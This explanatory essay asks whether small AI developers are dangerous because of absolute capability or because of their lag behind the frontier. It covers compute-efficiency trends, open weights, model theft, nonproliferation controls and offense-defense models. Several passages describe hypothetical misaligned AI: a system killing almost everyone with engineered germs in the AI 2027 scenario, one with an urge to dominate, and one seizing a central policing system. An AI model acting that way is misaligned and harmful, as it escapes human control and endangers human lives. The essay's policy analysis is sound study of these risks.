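# Is a small AI developer dangerous because of what its system can do, or because of how far it trails the best systems?

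## Why a given AI capability gets cheaper while the best systems improve

Training an AI system takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, a resource known as "compute". The most advanced systems need so much compute that few organisations can pay for it, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Language models have followed a similar path. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to reach the same performance for a tenth of the price.

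People draw opposite conclusions about what this trend means for small developers, meaning groups that train, copy or modify AI systems on budgets far below those of the leading companies. Some argue that if a dangerous system costs a billion dollars today, efficiency gains will eventually put an equally dangerous one within reach of a small group. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI trends, gives an example: if innovations spread easily, then soon after the best systems can help novices make biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train such systems themselves. Others reply that the frontier (the most capable AI systems at a given date) will have moved by then, so the small group's system will be outdated and outmatched.

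This exchange confuses who gets a capability first with who can do harm with it. The reply about the moving frontier answers the first question. It answers the second only if harm depends on relative capability, meaning how a system compares with the strongest systems that others hold at the same time. If harm instead depends on absolute capability, meaning what a system can do regardless of what other systems exist, then a small group becomes dangerous as soon as it crosses the relevant harm threshold, even if someone else crossed it years earlier. A harm threshold is the level of capability at which a given kind of serious harm becomes feasible for whoever holds the system.

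The harm may come from misuse, in which a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, or from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. How much a stronger system elsewhere can help depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much effort or capability a defender needs to cancel a given amount on the attacker's side.

### One shift, two effects

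Pilz, Heim and Brown give the falling price a simple formal shape. A developer invests *i* dollars. Hardware price performance, f_h, converts the dollars into a budget of *b* operations, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance *p*:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

The combined function f_c is their "compute investment efficiency". Chips deliver more operations per dollar every year, and better methods get more out of each operation, so the same investment *i* yields higher performance *p* next year than it does this year. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a system's error on test data. A capability is what the system can do as a result, such as solve programming problems, and it can appear abruptly even while performance improves smoothly.

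As efficiency improves, the whole curve of performance against investment shifts, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment can yield higher performance, for the largest company as well as for a university group.

The authors then follow three kinds of developer: large compute investors who advance the frontier, secondary actors such as small AI companies, and compute-limited actors such as individuals or academic researchers. A system gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. At time 0 nobody can afford it. The large investor reaches it at time 1, the secondary actor at time 2 and the individual at time 3, although none of them has raised its spending. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation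 of Dangerous Capabilities*, add a second threshold, in which the large investor already has Y, an even more dangerous capability, when the secondary actor reaches X.

Both sides of the dispute therefore start from a true premise, because the same shift that brings X within the small group's reach also carries the leader up to Y. The model can't settle the dispute because it doesn't cover whether the leader's having Y protects the people whom X could hurt. Pilz and colleagues think stronger systems may help defenders in cybersecurity but may not in biotechnology, a view they base on the nature of those fields rather than on the curves.

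The three-actor story rests on simplifying assumptions that the paper later relaxes. It holds each actor's spending constant, but AI companies' investments rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest. It also gives every actor the same efficiency gains, but leading companies increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture and data in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Accounting for these differences widens the lead, while performance ceilings narrow it. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and on a task like that the leader has little room to improve while others catch up. The remaining assumption, that each actor has only the systems it trains itself, matters most for small developers.

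### Estimates of the rate

The hardware part of the trend is fairly well measured. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of price performance about every two years, or 1.4 times a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 1.3. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives the published estimates as a 3-fold to 60-fold reduction each year in the compute needed to reach a given capability. A system that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors in 2022 would need roughly 1,000 two years later at the low end of that range, and three at the high end.

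The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they estimated that developers could match an earlier model's performance with half the compute after 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Their estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason at length.

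A middle figure of about 6 times a year comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted the scores of 179 models on 38 tests to a single capability scale, C, and assumed that C grows with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Within a family of models that share a training recipe, the slope gives *k*. Any rise in *b* from year to year then counts as algorithmic progress. The estimate of *k* is weak because only three families, all generations of Meta's Llama, had enough data. Two of them imply algorithmic progress of 4 and 5 times a year, the third implies 20 times, and the full range is 1 to 50 times.

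Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, gives the high figure. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. One level implied a 30,000-fold fall, which shows how much a few unusual models can skew so small a dataset. A critic replying to the post suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, but agreed that 3-fold a year was too low.

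Some of the spread thus comes from thin data, but the estimates also measure different things. Scher usefully distinguishes catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to do something already achieved, from frontier progress, which is the contribution of better algorithms to achieving something new. A follower knows the thing is possible, may know how the leader did it, and can train on text that the leader's system produces, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate, but Scher included them, which is surely right for judging a small developer's prospects.

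Distillation also makes the access and performance effects less symmetrical, because it helps followers in a way that it cannot help leaders. It lowers the cost of matching an existing system but, as Epoch AI points out, does not let a developer with the same compute surpass the best system so far.

Other evidence suggests that small developers gain less from algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with individual innovations removed, to see how much compute each had saved. All the savings they could find at small scale, including those from other researchers' work, came to less than 100-fold, while the 2024 study implies 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023. Much of the gap seems to come from innovations that save more as compute grows. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models,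 was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues infer that progress has favoured developers with more compute.

However, their experiments were tiny and did not test better data or post-training, which Epoch AI's author suspects account for much of the progress. The bias also need not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers under a long-term limit on compute might find algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The Epoch AI author's best guess, including post-training, is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. For a small developer that can learn from existing systems, a rate near that guess seems more plausible than either end of the published range.

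### A worked example

The effect of these rates on the delay takes one line of algebra. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a capability first costs R times what a small developer can spend, and the cost falls by a factor of g every year. After *t* years the cost has fallen by g to the power *t*, and the small developer can pay once that equals R:

t = ln R / ln g

Suppose a system costs $1 billion and a small developer has $1 million, so R is 1,000. Suppose also that hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and that spending at the frontier grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the pace *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives for investment in compute hardware over the past decade. Multiplying the hardware factor by the rate of algorithmic progress gives g. The last column compares the small developer's effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms)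 with the frontier developer's when the small developer can first afford the system.

| Algorithmic progress per year | g | Delay for the small developer | Leader's advantage in effective compute by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 4.8 years | about 80,000-fold |
| 6× | 8.4 | 3.2 years | about 20,000-fold |
| 16× | 22.4 | 2.2 years | about 8,000-fold |
| 60× | 84 | 1.6 years | about 4,000-fold |

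In the first row, the leader's budget has grown to about $82 billion by the time the small developer spends its $1 million. Both have the same efficiency, so the ratio of their budgets is also the ratio of their effective compute. The delay doesn't depend on the leader's spending, so even if that spending grew tenfold a year, the small developer would reach the original capability on the same date. The 4.8-year delay and the 80,000-fold gap in effective compute are therefore both correct readings of the table.

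Capability rises only with the logarithm of compute, so an 80,000-fold advantage in compute gives a much smaller advantage in ability. With the average *k* that Ho and colleagues found, 0.168, the advantage is about 1.9 points on their scale. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so the lead in the example is large, at a little under twice the gap between those two models.

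The weakest assumption is that g is the same for both developers. If the small one got only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale, at most a factor of about 1.5 a year, it would wait more than nine years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a million-dollar budget, because the experiments behind the 1.5 figure stopped at around 10^18 operations, while GPT-3 cost $4.6 million and took on the order of 10^23.

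### Routes around the cost of training

All this applies to a group that trains its system from scratch, but the simplest alternative is to download one. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and modify it, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. The group then doesn't have to pay for the original training. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train, Barnett notes, but a cluster of only a few can run it, and the parameters of the top open models take up about one terabyte. In this case a small developer has to wait for a company to publish a model, so the relevant figure is the measured lag of open-weight models behind the frontier.

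A group that has a model's parameters can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on material the group chooses. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of models whose parameters they keep private. These companies can watch what customers do and refuse service, but they permanently lose that control if they publish the parameters.

Distillation needs access only to a stronger system's outputs. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model it learned from and took 3% of the compute, by Epoch AI's account. That count leaves out the cost of the larger model, which somebody else had already paid. If a small developer could make the same saving on the billion-dollar system above, its wait at 3-fold algorithmic progress would shrink from 4.8 years to about 2.4. (The higher estimates of catch-up already include some distillation, so one should not apply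 the saving to them a second time.)

Capabilities can also spread through theft, which a leading company cannot prevent simply by declining to publish. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and major terrorist groups to attempt it. Ordinary training leaves copies of a model's parameters on many chips, so a thief has several places to look, and Barnett describes verifiably deleting these copies as an unsolved problem. A thief needs the skill to break in and enough hardware to run the stolen model, and gets a capability as advanced as the best systems have reached at the time of the theft.

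## The absolute view: a dangerous capability stays dangerous when it becomes cheap

Whether a small group trains its system, downloads it or steals it, people who judge danger by absolute capability make the same argument:

1. Some serious harms need only a fixed level of capability.
2. The target, such as a human body or an unpatched computer, does not grow stronger because a better model exists elsewhere.
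3. The cost of reaching that level of capability falls every year.
4. As the cost falls, the number of holders rises.
5. Some of the holders are malicious or careless.
6. Therefore the chance that someone causes the harm rises, however far the frontier has moved by then.

The evidence on efficiency supports premise 3, and premise 4 follows from it unless somebody restricts access. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, the only one that mentions better systems, and it is true as stated. For example, in 2017 hackers published an attack tool, stolen from the US National Security Agency, that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had already released a patch, but many organisations had not installed it, and an attack that June used the flaw to do about $10 billion of damage.

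However, a critic can accept all of this and still expect someone to use the better model to write the patch and get it installed, or to develop a vaccine and distribute it. Premise 2 is therefore too weak to support the conclusion, which follows only if nobody will strengthen the target in time. That is much more plausible for some harms than for others.

### Easy nukes

The best-known statement of the view, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), is about technology in general. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

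Bostrom's main example is the nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of in 1933. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no non-state group is known to have had one. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. In that case, any inventive science student could sooner or later have destroyed a city. Szilard could have tried to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stay quiet he would have had to tell them why. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but some students would have worked out the reason for the ban. It could have confiscated batteries and glass, but people would have hidden plenty of them.

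The danger in this story is the same whatever weapons the great powers hold by then. A government could threaten to retaliate with hydrogen bombs, but it could not use them to shield a city from a student with a battery. Some attackers would not care about retaliation. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom generalises from the example in his vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population,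 or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

A technology is not a black ball just because it is easy to build. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one success anywhere would be enough. He also allows that the danger from easy nukes would end if somebody found an affordable way to keep the explosions from doing unacceptable damage. On his account, a cheap capability stays dangerous for as long as there is no protection against it.

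Easy nukes would be easy to make from the moment of discovery, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a barrier that falls gradually. His "Moore's Law of Mad Science", as *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* reports it, is that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The name is a joking reference to Gordon Moore's prediction about transistors, and the rate is not a measurement. Still, a steady fall in the minimum can produce a much faster rise in the number of people above it, because IQ scores follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 15. If the minimum fell from 160 to 145, which would take 22.5 years at Yudkowsky's rate, the share of people above it would grow from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 740.

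But intelligence is only one barrier. Someone who learned from the internet how to design a nuclear bomb would still have no plutonium. A cheap AI system can substitute for expertise far more easily than for materials, so the law applies best to harms where attackers mainly lack expertise.

### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptography is a better guide than nuclear weapons to how AI might spread, because anyone can copy a file, whereas fissile material is scarce. For about thirty years after the Second World War, the US government had a near-monopoly on advanced encryption, partly because the work needed special machines or mainframes that cost millions of dollars. In the 1970s academic researchers developed and published public-key encryption, but most people could not use it until the early 1990s, when personal computers became powerful enough to run the RSA algorithm. Export controls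 then stopped working, because anyone could send the software abroad over the internet. By about 2000 the government had lost control of the technology.

Powerful AI systems share the traits that made encryption software hard to control. They cost a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy, they are commercially valuable, and better hardware makes them easier to run. Some of the people who build them also believe in publishing them.

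The spread of encryption turned out well because encryption mainly protects people, and it made banks and private citizens harder to attack. If cheap computing had made codes easier to break than to strengthen, bank accounts and state secrets would have become less safe every year, and the researchers who published their methods would look reckless. The comparison therefore supports premises 3 and 4, about falling cost and rising numbers, but not the conclusion. Whether a capability does harm as it spreads depends on the offense-defense balance, and the history of encryption gives no evidence about that balance for AI.

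### Harm from compact models

Some AI systems are already cheap enough to test the argument on. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, studied language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on consumer hardware. Puri collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six tests and found that the size needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the computing power that four harmful campaigns, each modelled on real events, would need.

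| Campaign | Real events behind it | What the models have to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing, or fraudulent emails aimed at chosen people | A 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million | About ten emails to each of 1,000 employees |
| Fake nude images for extortion | DeepNude, a 2019 program that people downloaded over 95,000 times in its first week | About 100,000 images |
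| Voice cloning | Telephone scams that imitate a relative or friend | Spoken replies within a second or two |
| Political botnet | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 messages on Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 short posts |

Puri made the estimates by running several models on an Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip outside US export controls, and measuring the computation needed for each piece of text, image or speech. The upper estimates include a tenfold margin for steps the simulation omitted. Even with that margin, ten such chips would be enough for any of the campaigns, and a buyer could get them on eBay for thousands of dollars. Regulators could not solve the problem by lowering their limits on compute, because many ordinary business and academic tasks need more of it than these campaigns do. An attacker could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content with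 the computation used for one protein-structure experiment.

These results show that a lack of computing power would not stop such a campaign, but they don't show that the campaign would succeed. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough for the job, and that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. The spear-phishing simulation also assumes that the attacker has already broken into the company's email accounts, which may well be the harder part.

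All four campaigns also fall far short of mass killing. Puri argues that an attacker who designed a deadly pathogen with AI might need little compute to cause a catastrophe, but the simulations do not test this. They show a low harm threshold for fraud and fake images. The threshold for mass killing could be much higher, and small models could take years longer to reach it.

### The arithmetic of many holders

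Suppose small groups do eventually cross such a threshold. How much would their number matter? Let *p* be the chance that one holder causes a catastrophe in a given year, and N the number of holders. If the holders act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The values below are illustrative and do not come from any estimate of the real risk.

| Holders | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.0001% |
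|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 500 | 39% | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% | 0.5% |

If each holder has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, five holders would cause about one every 200 years, while 5,000 would cause about five a year. To lower the yearly risk from 5,000 holders to 0.5%, defense would have to cut each holder's chance about a thousandfold, to one in a million. Halving each holder's chance would leave a 92% risk of at least one catastrophe a year. Moderate improvements in defense therefore achieve little once a dangerous capability has spread widely.

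Bostrom reaches a similar result about motives. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves, would reduce the risk from a technology like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%. Halving their number prevents disaster only if the number needed to devastate civilisation lies between the old total and the new one, and that number could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude.

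The formula assumes that the holders' risks are independent, which is unrealistic because they all depend on what the same technology can do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a certain model makes catastrophe feasible. If it does, each holder has a 0.5% chance per year of causing one, and if it doesn't, nobody can. The average chance per holder is still 0.1%, and five holders still give about 0.5%. But 5,000 holders now give 20% instead of 99%, which is still a serious risk, and adding more holders never raises the figure above 20%.

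Holders also influence one another. Bostrom expects one attack to inspire others, because everyone would then know it could be done. If the average number of attacks stays the same, copying clusters them, so more years pass without one and the bad years are worse. Governments might also clamp down after the first attack and make the next one harder.

The largest uncertainty is in *p*, which combines the chances that a holder wants to cause mass harm, tries to, and succeeds. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. At that rate, *p* would be one in a million if the holders were a random sample of the public and every member of the residual among them attacked successfully within the year. The risk would then be only 0.5% with 5,000 holders, and it would take about five million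 holders to reach 99%.

How many people have a dangerous capability depends heavily on how they get it. Only a limited number of groups will ever train powerful systems from scratch, even at a thousandth of today's cost, but millions of people could download one. On these figures, publishing a dangerous model would raise the risk much more than a fall in the cost of training an equivalent one.

History also suggests that *p* is low. Few groups have tried to kill on a large scale with biological or nuclear weapons. Bostrom names two that sought such weapons and would probably have used them, Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Aum spent heavily on producing anthrax but failed because it grew an animal vaccine strain that was harmless to people. Trained virologists already have much of the knowledge that Aum lacked, and hardly any have used it to attack anyone. If each of 5,000 capable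 people had a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, we would expect about five catastrophes a year, which has not happened.

This record is weaker evidence about a future in which the capability is cheap. Virologists go through years of training and supervision, and they have careers to lose. A downloadable model would also reach people without that background. Past attempts were rare partly because they were difficult, and someone who would never spend years learning microbiology might try a project that takes a few weeks. An AI system that recognised Aum's mistake could have removed one cause of its failure, though the cult would still have had to produce and spread a working agent. A value of *p* well below 0.1% seems right for the people who could attempt such an attack today, but how far it would rise as attacks became easier is unknown. The calculation also leaves out carelessness,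 which matters most if a single misaligned system could take over once somebody released it.

### Keeping the number of holders small

If a thousandfold improvement in defense is too much to hope for, the alternative is to stop the capability from spreading. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes nonproliferation modelled on the controls for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It expects rival great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Terrorists and small hostile states are less predictable, so the paper proposes limiting what they can do instead of relying on deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that Aum, with limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured over 5,000 when it released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. They argue that a similar group could do far worse with step-by-step guidance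 from an AI system.

They want a technology to spread widely if it favours defenders. If it favours attackers, they want states to limit it when the harm could be catastrophic, and they consider limits debatable when the harm would stay local. They think biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure both call for limits. A new pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure, and the software that runs power and water systems may go unpatched for years because operators cannot interrupt the service or the supplier has gone out of business. Frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is less exposed.

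Their controls cover chips, model parameters and access to finished systems:

- Sellers of high-end AI chips would need a licence that records each chip and its recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips stay where they should. Chips could also report their location and shut down without regular authorisation.
- Companies would protect their models' parameters well enough to keep out terrorists and disloyal employees, though the authors think it implausible to keep out a superpower's spies. States would agree not to allow the publication of any model as capable as an expert virologist.
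- Companies would train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and verify the identity of scientists who need hazardous knowledge. Governments would test these safeguards.

The ban on publication matters most for how many people have a model, because nobody can recall a leaked model. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online for anyone to download.

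Hendrycks and colleagues justify chip controls by a correlation of over 95% between training compute and models' scores on standard tests. But the compute needed for any fixed capability keeps falling, and on the absolute view that capability remains dangerous, so the controls offer less protection over time. Rules that keep a terrorist group from acquiring 10,000 processors achieve nothing once it needs only ten, and ten unrestricted chips are already enough for the campaigns that Puri simulated. A ban on publishing parameters would work for longer, because small groups would have to pay for training themselves, but it too would stop working once they could afford to. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues that society should use such a delay to prepare and not count on keeping the capability contained.

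Permanently keeping a very cheap capability out of the wrong hands would take something closer to Bostrom's remedy, policing that can intercept anyone who starts to prepare an attack. In one version, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers respond when it finds any. He calculates that monitoring the whole world at $140 per person per year would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom describes the scheme to show what intensive surveillance could look like, and he says almost nothing about its obvious dangers. If a capability that can devastate civilisation becomes cheap and no adequate defense exists, societies may have to choose between surveillance on something like that scale and living with the risk.

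## The relative view: defenders with stronger systems neutralize weaker ones

People who judge danger by relative capability think societies can defend themselves with stronger AI systems, which they consider a better option than mass surveillance or resignation. They accept that a dangerous capability spreads as it gets cheaper, but argue that the best tools still belong to large companies and governments, most of which want to prevent the harm. By the time a small group can attack a network with a given system, the network's operator can defend it with a much better one. On this view, the group is dangerous only if its system can beat the defenses it meets.

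### "My good AI against your bad AI"

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took this view in a January 2024 interview with TIME. Asked about publishing powerful models that people might misuse, he said society could either keep the technology secret and hope that bad actors never get it, or open it up as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and the bad actors "always trail behind". He preferred the second strategy, in which "it's my good AI against your bad AI". If somebody built an AI system with an urge to dominate, he expected smarter, good systems to take it down, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people.

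The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open models. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons anyway, and he called guns a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. That reply weakens his analogy, because the police don't prevent most shootings. A society can survive those shootings, but the absolute view is mainly about harms so severe that a society must prevent every one.

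His strategy has another difficulty. If companies publish their best models, bad actors get those models too. The good side then no longer has a better model, so it has to win through money, numbers and quicker use.

LeCun also argues separately that the danger is small. He told TIME that the systems of early 2024 did not help people make bioweapons, though he allowed that future systems were "a different story". In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said that people widely overstate the risks of AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons, and he compared limits on access to limits on the printing press in the 15th century. This argument doesn't depend on the relative view, because the quality of the defenders' models doesn't matter if small groups can't get a model that crosses a harm threshold.

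Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes the defenses in more detail. He promotes "defensive acceleration", the idea that society should develop protective technologies faster. In July 2025 he applied it to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which a misaligned AI system kills almost everyone with engineered germs in 2030. Kokotajlo reprinted Buterin's essay and answered it point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025).

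Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI system godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same. He argues that a world able to cure cancer and ageing by 2029 could also clean its indoor air and screen constantly for new viruses. He roughly estimates that better air would cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. He thinks the combined 18-fold reduction would stop even measles from spreading.

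In Buterin's story, the attacker has the best AI system and the defenders have the second best. If he is right that the second best is good enough, a small developer who trails by years should be much easier to stop. But the protection he describes comes from filters, lamps and secure software that people have already installed, and a lead in AI would not provide these by itself. He also thinks defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, so he wants AI capabilities to spread. Supporters of the relative view therefore disagree about whether a large lead is reassuring, depending on whether they trust the leader.

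Kokotajlo replied that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, but that defenders six months behind would probably lose, perhaps to a strategy they had not thought of. The same reasoning favours defenders against a small developer, because in that case the defenders are ahead.

### From a stronger model to a protected target

Defenders can use a stronger system in several ways, and each takes work that the system's owner may never do.

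Defenders with a stronger system can find and fix software flaws before a weaker system finds them. By 2025, AI systems were finding flaws at scale. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* reports that the company XBOW submitted over 1,000 new vulnerabilities in a few months to HackerOne, which collects such reports. In a contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven teams together found 54 new flaws in four hours of computing.

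But before a list of flaws protects anyone, someone has to confirm each flaw, write a patch that breaks nothing else and release it, and each operator has to install it before an attacker finds the same flaw. The victims of the June 2017 attack had not installed the patch in time. Buterin would avoid that step for new software by having developers run the flaw-finding system before release. He expects them eventually to find every flaw in the code that matters most, though he concedes that an attacker who alone had such a system would do well at first. His evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which an AI research tool compiled on the assumption that developers use top-quality security techniques. The trend is therefore weak evidence about ordinary software, and Buterin admits that he is more optimistic than most experts.

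In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) proposes a "digital immune system" for detecting attacks. Its models would learn how a power grid or a DNA laboratory normally behaves, flag anything unusual and respond within moments. Banks already use this method to catch fraudulent transactions within milliseconds.

A lead in general-purpose AI gives defenders only limited help, because a detector depends on data about the system it protects. Nouri says an off-the-shelf chatbot will not defend the grid. The operator has to share sensitive records, and somebody has to train a detector on them, test it, connect it to equipment that can act on its warnings and protect it from tampering. The detector also has to be right almost all the time, because one that checks a million events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand gives the staff 1,000 false alarms daily. Small utilities and schools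 often lack the staff for this work, so Nouri wants the government to help them with tested tools and instructions. He adds that tools for detecting AI-generated disinformation are not keeping up with it.

Pilz and colleagues point out that large companies may keep an advantage even after a performance ceiling has let others match the quality of their models. The large companies own far more chips, so they can run more copies of a model or run them faster. That helps with work that is easy to divide, such as searching millions of files for flaws.

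The companies would have to devote those chips to defense, though, and Nouri observes that most of their investment goes into making general-purpose models more capable. Defenders also have to spread their effort, while an attacker can concentrate. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies for every one that a small group runs, and divides them equally among 10,000 organisations. If the group attacks only one organisation, it has ten times as many copies there as the company does. Shared software reduces this disadvantage, because one patch can protect everyone who uses the same program. Extra copies therefore help defenders least when every organisation has its own equipment and makes its own mistakes.

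**Identifying and deterring attackers.** A stronger system might trace an attack to its source, as LeCun's comparison with the police suggests. The authorities would still have to reach the attacker, who may live in a country that won't cooperate. Deterrence also requires the attacker to fear punishment. Thieves who want to enjoy their money usually fear it, but the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual don't.

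Buterin distrusts this approach because a powerful AI system could take over a central policing system. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo answers that societies sometimes have no choice but to go after attackers. They deal with murder, for example, by catching murderers, because they can't give everybody body armour.

Buterin relies on another kind of deterrence. An AI system that already holds a powerful position has good reason not to try an attack that would probably fail at least in part. This deters attackers with a lot to lose, but a small group may have very little to lose.

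### How the balance changes with investment

Scholars often express the offense-defense balance as a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, notice that this definition assumes the ratio is the same at every scale, so that $6 million would overcome $2 million. They drop the assumption and make the attacker's expected success S depend on both sides' investments, A for the attacker and D for the defender:

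E[S] = F(A, D)

They then ask what happens when A and D grow together. AI makes this a practical question because better tools let both sides do more, even if neither spends more.

Garfinkel and Dafoe first imagine a country that builds a wall along its border. Invaders can go around a wall that covers only half the border, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that France would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

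Their model of an invasion gives the same pattern. The attacker can strike at any of several points, and the defender doesn't know which, so it has to spread its forces evenly. In an example with ten points, the attacker can fit at most one unit of troops at each point, and only the troops beyond twice the defender's force there get through. If each army has one unit, 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two units each, 1.2 units get through, but with five units each, none do.

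For cyberattacks, Garfinkel and Dafoe count "zero days", which are flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. If a system contains N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, then

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws, the attacker can expect the following number of zero days:

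| Flaws the defender finds | Attacker finds as many | Attacker finds half as many | Attacker finds a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The defender's relative lead is constant within each column, but the number of zero days rises and then falls. Early on, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more to use. Later, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, so few are left for the attacker. A tenfold lead therefore helps a defender who has found 99 flaws much more than one who has found 50. In this model, the outcome depends on both the defender's relative capability and the share of all flaws it has found.

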